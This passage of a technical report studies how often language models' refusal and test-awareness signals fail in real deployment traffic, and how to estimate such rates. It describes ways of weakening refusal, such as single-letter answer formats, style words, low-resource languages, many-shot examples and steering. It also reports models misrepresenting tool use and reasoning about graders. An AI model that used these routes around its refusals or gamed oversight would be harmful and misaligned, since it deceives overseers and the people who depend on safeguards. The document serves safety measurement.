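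Another estimator, PPI++, uses the flags only to reduce noise in a labelled random sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that it works better with poor detectors. PPI++ adds λ(f − f_L) to the event rate among the labelled contexts, where f_L is the share of labelled contexts that the detector flags and λ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. If the labelled sample contains unusually few flagged contexts, the estimate moves up. In the example, PPI++ would reduce the variance by only about 7%, because most flags are wrong.

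### Error rates that do not transfer

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity have to be accurate for the traffic being scanned, and those from another dataset can be badly off. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, Gao used 100 independent harmless cases to set a probe's threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of such cases would raise an alarm. On new harmless cases, 18.7% did. An excess that large would have had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring if the new cases had come from the same distribution, so the problem was that the calibration sample didn't represent the new cases, rather than that it was too small.

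Comparisons between rates are even easier to get wrong. Fiedler studied AI judges that grade models' exam answers, which are outputs rather than internal states. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using shared error rates to correct both models' scores there led to a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. The same could happen when comparing evaluation awareness in tests and in real use, if the probe makes more mistakes on one kind of text.

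The labelled contexts should therefore come from the log that the developer is scanning. Nearly every context in the log is a non-event, so a random sample measures specificity well. But if events occur in 1 in 10,000 contexts, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one, which is too few to measure sensitivity. Developers have to measure sensitivity on events they already know of or have constructed, which are probably easier to detect than the ones they haven't thought of. If they correct for a sensitivity of 90% but the detector catches only 45% of real events, the true rate is twice the corrected estimate. If a scan of n contexts flags nothing, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/(n × Se), where Se is the sensitivity, and this bound grows without limit as sensitivity approaches zero.

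### Auditing by score

Reviewers can avoid estimating specificity by labelling the flagged contexts. In the example, they would read about 1,090 contexts and find the 90 real events. They would still need to know how many events the detector missed.

Stratified auditing handles both parts. The developer ranks the contexts by how suspicious they look, for example by combining a high harmfulness rating with a low refusal score, and cuts the ranking into groups called strata. Reviewers label a random sample from each stratum. If stratum h makes up a share W of all contexts, and reviewers find k events among n labels in it, the estimate is

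π̂ = Σ W(h) × k(h)/n(h).

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for online platforms that must report how well they moderate content. If the classifier ranks the items poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because human labelers decide what counts as an event. When a filter is used alone, its errors can bias the estimate.

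Suppose a developer has a million contexts and can label 4,000 of them. Reviewers label the 1,000 most suspicious contexts and find 100 events. They also label 3,000 random contexts from the other 999,000 and find none. The 100 events amount to 1 in 10,000 of all contexts. But by the rule of three, the rate among the other 999,000 could be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would add another 999 events. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

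If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a purely random sample of the same 4,000 labels would probably contain no events, because the expected number is 0.4. A random sample with no events would give an upper limit of 7.5 in 10,000, slightly lower than the stratified audit's, but would leave reviewers no events to study. Stratified auditing provides real examples and a firm lower limit on the rate, but it doesn't reduce the upper limit. Reviewers would need to label about 30,000 contexts from the unlabelled bulk to bring its upper limit down to 1 in 10,000. Dividing the bulk into finer strata doesn't help unless reviewers assume that events become rarer as contexts look less suspicious.

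A single event among the 3,000 labels in the bulk would also change the estimate, from 100 events in the million to 433, because each label there stands for 333 contexts.

The usual rule for dividing labels minimises the variance by giving each stratum a number proportional to W√(π(1 − π)), where π is the event rate within the stratum. If the bulk's rate were 1 in 10,000, the rule would assign it about 97% of the labels, even though reviewers find the most events per label in the top stratum. Nobody knows these rates in advance, but *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) proposes two ways to approximate the best split when estimating a classifier's accuracy. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) recommends labelling extra items from rare score ranges, because the same number of labels then gives a narrower interval. When events are extremely rare, that narrower interval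 may be unreliable if it depends on having seen no events in the bulk.

The labels can be wrong too. People tend to miss more positives when positives are rare, which would make an empty bulk sample look more reassuring than it should. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this on a medical labelling platform. Positives made up 20% of the unlabelled cases and either 20% or 50% of the cases that gave labellers feedback. They conclude that raising the share of positives among the feedback cases, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating those probabilities can all reduce misses. An auditor could mix known off-events into the review queue to reduce misses, and would also learn how many the reviewers still miss. The problem may be worse for events at 1 in 10,000, which are much rarer than the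 positives in that experiment.

### A million turns are not a million draws

All the intervals so far assume independent draws. Turns from the same conversation share a topic, a writing style and much of the same text, so if the refusal state is off at one turn, it is more likely to be off at the next. The sample then contains less information than the same number of independent turns would.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for this. Let e be 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. Then

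SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/n²) Σ (e(i) − p̂)(e(j) − p̂),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different turns in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If turns in a cluster tend to agree, the sum is positive and the error grows. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one. Matching that precision with independent questions would take only about a ninth as many.

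When all clusters contain m turns and any two turns in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50,000 conversations of 20 turns each and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 10.5, so the million turns estimate the rate about as precisely as 95,000 independent ones would.

If the scan finds no events, the clustered and naive formulas both give zero. A cautious alternative is to apply the rule of three to the number of clusters. For 50,000 conversations, the bound is 6 in 100,000, which is 20 times the bound for a million independent turns. This bound assumes the worst case, in which an off-event always fills a whole conversation.

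Conversations may also be too small to treat as independent clusters, because one user or prompt template can account for many of them. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their habits very little over time, so someone whose writing style suppresses the refusal state could suppress it in many conversations. They also found large spikes of prompts with identical templates in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. If one such template suppresses the state, thousands of off-events could have a single cause, and the estimated rate would depend heavily on whether the scan included that template.

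*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The study used WildChat to test monitors that look for groups of accounts working together to copy a model. These monitors examine query text rather than activations, but the same statistics apply. One monitor raised no false alarms in 960 windows of ordinary traffic, each covering a set of accounts over one week. If the windows are independent, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.3%. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and treating the week as the independent unit raises the bound to about 12%.

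Later data showed that the smaller, naive bound was far too low. Khilar froze the monitor's design and ran it on 17 new weeks, where the same version gave false alarms in 1.9% of windows, six times that bound. Ordinary users' behaviour was also more coordinated in the new weeks. Extra windows from the original 24 weeks could not have revealed this kind of variation between weeks.

Studies often leave out this kind of dependence. For example, the intervals in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* don't account for several coding sessions coming from the same repository. A simple remedy is to resample whole users or whole weeks, recompute the rate each time, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. This needs enough users or weeks, and at least a few events. Drawing only one turn from each user would also remove the dependence between a user's turns,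 but the estimate would no longer measure exposure per message.

### The reach of a scan

The main advantage of scanning is that it needs no model of the text. The contexts come from the deployment distribution, so nobody has to guess which kinds of text switch the state off. A scan can find causes that nobody has thought of, such as an unusual format or a rare combination of topics. It can also measure several states on the same contexts.

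This advantage depends on access to the log. Outsiders mostly have to use public collections such as WildChat, which Hicke and Tomlinson found unrepresentative of typical users.

Even with full access, scanning n contexts can't measure rates far below 1/n. Ruling out rates above 1 in a billion would take 3 billion independent contexts, about a day of ChatGPT messages at the volume OpenAI reported for July 2025. If off-events filled whole conversations of 20 turns, the same test would take 60 billion messages, or more than three weeks of traffic. Over that time, the users, the system prompt and even the model may change, and the count would no longer describe a single deployment distribution.

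## What has been observed in ordinary text so far?

No published study appears to have counted how often a refusal signal is off in real traffic. Some researchers have measured rates in real traffic, but almost always from what the model wrote rather than its activations. Others have measured activations, but on prompts they chose or wrote. Their experiments can show that an unusual format or a less common language weakens a refusal signal, but not how often that happens in deployment.

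### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The largest set of rates from real traffic comes from Williams and colleagues, who wanted to forecast, before a new OpenAI model was released, how often it would misbehave. They took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as extremist propaganda or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts. The researchers used the share of replies with each problem as its forecast rate. After the release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model to test the forecast.

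The 1.3 million conversations included about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

Across 60 pairs of model and misbehaviour, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the real rates ranged widely, from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, and forecasts that were always five times too high would still have a correlation of 1. Forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate.

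The researchers also compared how well their replays and a set of difficult prompts predicted the direction of change. The prompts, which OpenAI uses for testing, come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

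The replays had more trouble outperforming a much simpler method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer to the actual rate than this method did on only 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and they were no more accurate overall. They did better where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3.

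To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. This kept the model and users the same, so any gap probably came from differences between the replay system and the live product, such as how tools behaved. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

That result is encouraging for measuring internal states, because a score read just before the answer doesn't require the model to generate a reply. A developer could run a new model over old conversations and count the low scores. Tool behavior during the reply wouldn't affect the scores, although a wrong system prompt could. If scores carry over between deployments about as well as these outputs did, the estimated base rate should be within a factor of two or three of the true rate. No published study appears to have tested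 this.

Some of the measured rates concern failures to refuse. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the graders found help with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 replies per 100,000 and help with non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4. If no reply was counted in both categories, the combined rate is about 1 in 3,700. These figures resemble a joint rate for outputs, because they count turns in which the model should have refused and didn't. Calculating a conditional rate would also require counting the requests that the model did refuse. The figures also don't show how often the refusal signal was off, since the model can comply while the signal is on or refuse while it is off.

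### WildChat as a substitute for company logs

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, could replace them. WildChat's creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers replayed the last turn of 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

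On this evidence, WildChat can usually distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 100,000, but it can't reliably show small differences between models. It is probably also among the best material outsiders have for studying internal states, since anyone can run an open model on it and record the activations. However, Williams and colleagues compared WildChat only with ChatGPT traffic. Users of another product may write differently, and in agent work, much of the context can come from files and tools rather than users. Errors could also be much larger than the average of 2.44 for off-events that depend on one unusual kind of text.

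### Signs that a model suspects a test

Williams and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, using three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as a test or real use. A monitor searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested. Another monitor searched for metagaming, the researchers' term for reasoning about how people or graders would check GPT-5.2's work.

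| Measure | Real ChatGPT conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judges the conversation to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

All of these rates come from text and reasoning traces, not from activations. The detector's figure reflects what a model can infer when asked, not what GPT-5.2 represented while answering. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it judged to be tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The 5.38% is therefore closer to the share of traffic that looks like a test than to the share that GPT-5.2 represented as one.

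The figure for spoken awareness, about 1 in 5,600 conversations, excludes any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. It also depends on the grader and the model. One of the graders for the 20 misbehaviours covered almost the same behaviour, and it found about 1 case in 9,700 replies from GPT-5.2 and 1 in 45,000 from GPT-5.4.

The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures. Replies generated from real conversations therefore show far fewer signs of evaluation awareness than replies to traditional tests, so replays are a better way to estimate how a model will behave in use.

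The closest thing to a published activation rate over real traffic comes from the natural language autoencoders described earlier. Anthropic reports an evaluation-awareness rate of under 1% in Claude.ai conversations with users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. The rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned a test there, so a monitor that read only its words would have reported no awareness.

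Safety tests involve more harmful topics than real use does, but this alone probably doesn't explain the gap in awareness between them. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real conversations that had been flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Awareness was low, though not zero, in all of their samples of real use.

Anthropic's figure is based on activations from natural traffic in a widely used product, but it is not the base rate of the off-event. It covers only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and only users who opted in. The measure also depends on the sampled answers and is better suited to comparisons than to absolute rates.

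### Conversations that move a model away from its default persona

Ordinary conversations can move a chat model away from the helpful assistant role it was trained to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and while answering as itself. They then subtracted the average activation for the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its default persona.

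The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each of four subjects, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, giving 100 conversations per subject. The models stayed near their default persona in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away from it when users talked through emotional problems, as they might with a therapist, or discussed whether AI systems are conscious. All three models did this, regardless of which of the three other language models played the user.

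The latest user message had the most influence on where the next answer fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variance in that position from a numerical summary of the message's meaning, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. Technical questions and requests for checklists or edits kept a model near its default. It moved away when users shared their distress or asked it to describe its experiences or write in a particular author's voice.

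This affects how off-events cluster. If the score depends mainly on the latest message, a change of subject could bring a low score back up. But someone discussing a painful experience usually sends several similar messages in a row, so low scores would probably still come in runs.

A low projection makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. A separate experiment combined 2,750 first turns, each giving the model a role and an unrelated question, with 440 harmful requests in the second turn. Harmful answers were more common when the model was further from its default persona, and the correlation between the first-turn projection and the rate of harmful answers in the second turn had an absolute value of 0.39 to 0.52. Models close to the default very rarely gave harmful answers. When models were far from the default, the rate depended heavily on the role. A model playing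 a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the default.

These effects were measured in staged conversations, so they don't show how often the same thing happens in natural traffic. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but the researchers chose the topics, and simulated users may press a topic harder than real users do. The axis also measures persona rather than refusal.

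Lu and colleagues used 18,777 answers based on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations, to measure how much of the variation in activations relates to persona, and found 19% to 34%, depending on the model. Counting the answers that score below a threshold fixed in advance would give a rough off-rate for this persona score.

### Format

Research on refusal signals has so far relied on prompts chosen by researchers. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open version of each question by removing the answer options, asked Llama-3.1-8B each open question ten times, and looked at the questions it refused at least six times.

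For those questions, the activations had a cosine with the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12 when the question was open-ended and 0.035 to 0.038 when it was multiple-choice. The cosine was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts. Adding answer options therefore lowered the refusal signal almost to the level of harmless prompts, even though the hazardous subject was the same. The model also almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

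The main cause was the instruction to answer with a single letter. The researchers tracked the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as 99.5% of this model's refusals to the open questions did. With the answer options but without the instruction, the probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05, whereas only telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction affected Qwen3-8B's answers similarly, but that model's activations changed much less, and the measurement was based on few refused questions.

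Students often paste in multiple-choice questions, and developers who use a model to sort text often ask for one-word replies. One-word replies could plausibly weaken refusal as single-letter answers do, but Epifantsev and colleagues tested only single letters. Devbunova found that exam formats can also make an evaluation-awareness probe classify a prompt as a test. The same prompt could therefore raise the being-tested score and lower the refusal score, so a multiple-choice safety test may be a poor guide to either state in ordinary conversation.

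### Wording

Single words can also have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues appended each of 71,583 words to a few dozen harmless prompts and measured how far each word moved Qwen3.5-4B along their refusal-related direction. The words that lowered the score the most described a style, such as "poetic", "whimsical" and "sardonic". Appending the ten lowest-scoring words to 96 harmful prompts lowered the refusal rate by 18.6 percentage points compared with neutral words of similar length.

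They had also tried to guess which words would lower refusals. Their 24 guesses came from six groups, including educational, professional and fictional terms, and none of the groups measurably lowered refusals. This is a good reason to scan text instead of checking a list of suspected causes, since even researchers who study refusal guessed wrong.

Replacing a word can affect refusals as much as adding one. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the eight models they tested tended to refuse, and replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. Two users who want the same thing can therefore get different answers if they word their requests differently.

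The size of a word's effect doesn't show how often it causes an off-event. The vocabulary scan gave common and rare words equal weight and put every word at the end of the prompt, where few people would write it. Requests for something poetic are common, but few of them call for refusal.

### Language

Languages with little training text show the biggest differences. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) translated harmful and harmless prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with English and Yoruba for comparison. Ivanova counted how often the model failed to refuse a harmful prompt and used a silhouette score to measure how well its activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The score is close to 1 when two groups are far apart and close to 0 when they overlap.

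| Language | Harmful prompts not refused | Separation (silhouette score) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The model refused least in the languages where its activations barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. It may therefore fail to refuse because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, rather than because something suppresses an existing refusal signal. Both would count as off-events when estimating the base rate.

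The signal could be weak partly because Ivanova computed the separation scores at layer 30, which works well for English. The Bashkir refusal direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. Measuring only at layer 30 could therefore make the state look off when the model represents it at another layer. The choice of layer can't fully explain the weak signal, though, because the model also refused far less often in these languages.

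The failure rates count every answer that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. For Belarusian, about 24% of answers were not refusals, but only 16% counted as successful attacks. Google's translation software produced the translations, and Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of related languages, not as a native speaker. Real speakers may phrase requests differently or mix in Russian. The results come from one model and a fixed set of harmful prompts, so they measure how often that model fails on those prompts, not how often failures occur in ordinary traffic in these languages.

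### Earlier turns and the choice of threshold

Real requests often come after other messages, whereas most benchmark prompts stand alone. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harmless exchange beforehand weakens the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B. The signal is scored as the cosine between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. If the score is above zero, a gate switches on an extra safety mechanism.

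The gate failed to switch on for 14 of 200 harmful prompts (7.0%) when they stood alone, and for 21 (10.5%) when they followed a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. A net change of seven prompts is weak evidence of a real effect. These results make it unlikely that one harmless exchange routinely disables this signal, but they provide little evidence about long conversations.

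These off-rates have the same form as the conditional rate, but the prompts came from two safety benchmarks, and the percentages depend heavily on the benchmark and threshold. On a broader set of harmful prompts, the same gate with a threshold of zero missed 23.5% of the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. With a threshold of −0.1, it missed 3.3% for both models. At 0.2, it missed 43.7% for Llama and 99.0% for Qwen.

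Moving the cosine threshold from −0.1 to 0.2, a modest change on a scale from −1 to 1, increases Qwen's off-rate on harmful prompts from 3.3% to nearly 100%. Estimates from two scans of the same traffic could therefore differ thirtyfold because of the threshold alone, far more than the typical error from using WildChat instead of recent logs.

### Combining effects with how often they occur

Effects on chosen prompts can become part of a rate once someone measures how common each feature is. Divide the contexts that call for refusal into groups g that don't overlap, for example by language. The conditional off-rate is then

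Pr[ s(x) ≤ τ | R ] = Σ Pr[ g | R ] × Pr[ s(x) ≤ τ | g, R ],

where the sum runs over all groups. The first factor is a group's share of the contexts that call for refusal, and the second is how often the signal is off within that group.

As an invented example, suppose that 0.5% of the requests a model should refuse are in languages where the refusal signal is off 90% of the time, and that the signal is off for 1 in 500 of the other requests. The overall rate is then 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.002, or about 1 in 154. More than two thirds of the cases where the signal is off come from that 0.5% of requests. Scanning only the other languages would give a rate of 1 in 500, less than a third of the true rate.

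A developer can easily identify the language or format of every conversation in a log, then sample more heavily from groups where experiments have found a weak signal. The experiments can't supply each group's off-rate, because people's real requests differ from benchmark prompts even within one language. Conversations affected by causes that nobody has tested fall into a large remaining group, and the developer still has to estimate its off-rate by random sampling.

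## Do steering and adversarial search show how common the state is?

Experiments that switch the state off on purpose don't need the log and the many contexts that scanning does, but their success doesn't show that the state is often off in ordinary use. Researchers can switch it off by editing a model's activations while it runs, a technique known as steering, or by searching for text that has the same effect. Both methods often succeed, which can make the state seem fragile.

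That conclusion doesn't follow. The base rate is a sum over all possible inputs,

p = Σ D(x) × 1[ s(x) ≤ τ ],

where D(x) is the probability that input x arrives in deployment, and the bracket equals 1 if the state is off on x and 0 otherwise. Steering changes the activation that goes with an input, so it leaves every term of this sum as it was. A search finds inputs for which the bracket equals 1, but it doesn't measure how much probability such inputs have in total. A model whose refusal signal fails on 1 message in 1,000 and another whose signal fails on 1 in a trillion could give the same results in both experiments.

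### Steering can lower any score

To lower a projection score, researchers subtract a multiple λ of the direction r̂ from the activation. Because r̂ has length 1, the new score is

(a(x) − λr̂) · r̂ = s(x) − λ.

A large enough λ therefore pushes the score below any threshold, for any input and any model, even if the score never drops on real text. The experiment is useful for showing how the model behaves once the score is low. If the model stops refusing at a certain λ, that helps in choosing a threshold τ that matters for behaviour. A later section covers steering against evaluation awareness, which likewise shows how a model acts when it doesn't represent its input as a test.

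Steering can make a model comply with harmful requests even when a text attack fails. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) compared steering with a simple text attack that needs no access to activations, using 572 harmful prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of the prompts normally, 92.8% under the text attack and 99.0% under steering. A version trained to withstand disturbances to its activations complied with 0%, 0% and 91.0%. A better text attack might have worked on that version too, and the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. Still, the steering results alone would not have shown how differently the two models responded to the text attack.

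### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

Mishra and colleagues also prove the more general result that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the activation that steering produces. The map from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective.

Part of the reason is that prompts are countable, and finite in number for a model with a limited context window, whereas activation space is continuous. The activations of all prompts together therefore fill none of its volume, and a point chosen at random will almost surely miss them. But steering vectors aren't random. Researchers compute them from the same model's activations, so a steered activation might conceivably match a prompt's activation by construction.

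To rule this out, take a prompt to be steered and any other prompt as a candidate match. Let Θ stand for the model's parameters, r(Θ) for the activation that the layer computes on the steered prompt before adding the steering vector v(Θ), and r′(Θ) for the candidate's natural activation. Define

g(Θ) = ‖ r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ)) ‖²,

which is zero only if the two activations match. If the model's components are smooth enough and v is a difference of means, g is a real-analytic function, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single setting of the parameters with g above zero is therefore enough to complete the argument.

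Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. In the simplest case, they make every layer pass its input through unchanged and choose the embeddings so that the two sides can't be equal. It follows that, for any single candidate prompt, randomly drawn parameters produce a match with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that a finite amount of training preserves a closely related property, and Mishra and colleagues use this to extend their result to trained models. Because prompts are countable, the probability that any of them produces a match is also zero.

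A steering vector equal to the exact difference between two prompts' activations would force a match at one token, but a further theorem shows that the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

### Looking for a match anyway

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three open models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used 10 harmful prompts with steering that removes refusal, and 10 open-ended questions with steering that adds an "evil" persona.

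In one test, researchers used an algorithm that works backwards from activations to text. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the given activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token instead, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, and the model then behaved as if it had not been steered.

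This shows that no prompt of the same length reproduces the whole steered sequence, but it is weak evidence about a score read at the last token. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm had only about 100,000 candidates to check there. The twentieth position has around 10¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, and the test did not reach that position.

The other test allowed longer prompts. Before each harmful request, the researchers placed between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, a known way to weaken refusal. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this began to overcome refusal at 32 to 64 examples. But the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as the number of examples grew. The other models showed the same pattern, though the distance grew less steeply. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the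 examples and the steering vector defeat refusal by different mechanisms. In a smaller experiment, they told a model to copy a steered answer. It did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

### An off-event is a region

None of this rules out off-events in ordinary text, because any activation with a score at or below τ counts as one, even without a match. That includes half of activation space if the threshold runs through the middle.

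The two-number example from earlier shows the difference. The direction was (0.6, 0.8), the threshold was 2.1, and one harmful request had activation (6, 3) and score 6.0. Steering with λ = 5 moves the activation to (3, −1), which scores 1.0, so the state is off. By the theorem, no prompt produces exactly (3, −1). But the new request, with activation (2, 0.5), scored 1.6, which is also below the threshold, so the state was off without steering.

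The same example shows why distance from the steered point is a poor test of whether activations are in the off region. The unsteered request at (6, 3) is 5 units from that point. If a long run of examples moved the request to (−3, 2), it would be 6.7 units away, but its score would be −0.2, well below the threshold. The many-shot activations could have entered the off region in the same way, and the published distances aren't enough to tell whether they did.

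The mathematics behind the theorem also implies that no two different prompts produce the same activation, so if being in the same state required an exact match, no two different prompts could be in the same state. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close natural activations come to steered ones. Their proof doesn't cover models that store numbers at reduced precision, although their tests on one such model gave similar results.

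Evidence is mixed on how close steered activations are to natural ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that natural activations sit in regions, or basins, and that later layers pull nearby activations towards them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell in separate basins. Steering a harmless request into the refusal basin at a single token made the model refuse. If steering away from refusal likewise ends in the natural compliance basin, later layers may treat the steered activation much like a natural one. However, compliant answers mostly follow harmless requests, so finding many natural activations in the compliance basin doesn't show that harmful requests ever end up there.

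Other results suggest that steering produces activations that don't occur naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used simple problems such as counting forward from a day of the week. Steering in a straight line moved activations far from natural ones, while steering along a curved surface fitted to natural activations gave more natural outputs. The strength of steering may also matter. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering moves activations further from natural ones, but allows that they may come close to natural activations at some strengths.

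Text and steering can partly substitute for each other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) measured how optimised text suffixes changed the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then added that change as a steering vector without the suffix. On 30 prompts from a German-language task, this reproduced the behaviour 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the steering strength and whether the vector was averaged over prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared the activations that prompts and steering methods produce, and found that some methods come close to prompting.

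Epifantsev and colleagues' tests with multiple-choice prompts show that text people could plausibly write can come close to the region where refusal is off. The tests don't measure how often real text does so.

A direct test would start with a random sample of real contexts that call for refusal. Researchers would score the internal state in each context without steering, then steer the same contexts at increasing strengths until refusals begin to fail. They would then check whether any of the natural scores are as low as the scores at which refusals fail. If some are, they would compare refusal rates for natural and steered contexts with the same score. Similar rates would suggest that steering is a fair model of a naturally low score. If the model still refuses in the natural contexts, the steered results probably depend on something that real text doesn't produce.

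Finlayson and colleagues also detect unnatural activations by measuring how much a layer lengthens or shortens them. At the best layers, this method separated natural activations from statistically similar synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. Applying it to steered activations would show how far they are from anything that text produces. But only scores from unsteered activations can be used to estimate how common the state is, and collecting those scores requires scanning ordinary text.

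### What a search optimises

An automated search for triggering text tries some prompts, measures how strongly each one produces the target, changes the most promising ones and repeats. To find an off-event, it would look for inputs with the lowest s(x). Random sampling instead draws inputs in proportion to D(x), regardless of their scores.

Some searches train a second model to write the prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, report that theirs succeeded on 100% of a set of harmful requests and caused false statements in 85% of another set of tests. These rates measure the search's success, which depends on how it chooses prompts and how many attempts it gets.

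Even for the simplest search, the success rate reveals little about the base rate. Suppose a search draws up to 3 million random inputs and stops at the first off-event. It succeeds 95% of the time if the base rate is 1 in a million, and practically every time if the base rate is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 10,000. Someone could at least estimate the base rate of this search from the number of draws, but there is no formula for doing so when a search learns from its failures.

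Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, write that automated red teaming, which searches for failures, "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". Their method keeps that interpretation by drawing prompts from a distribution they define explicitly. They warn that the resulting probabilities still don't estimate how common a failure is in deployment.

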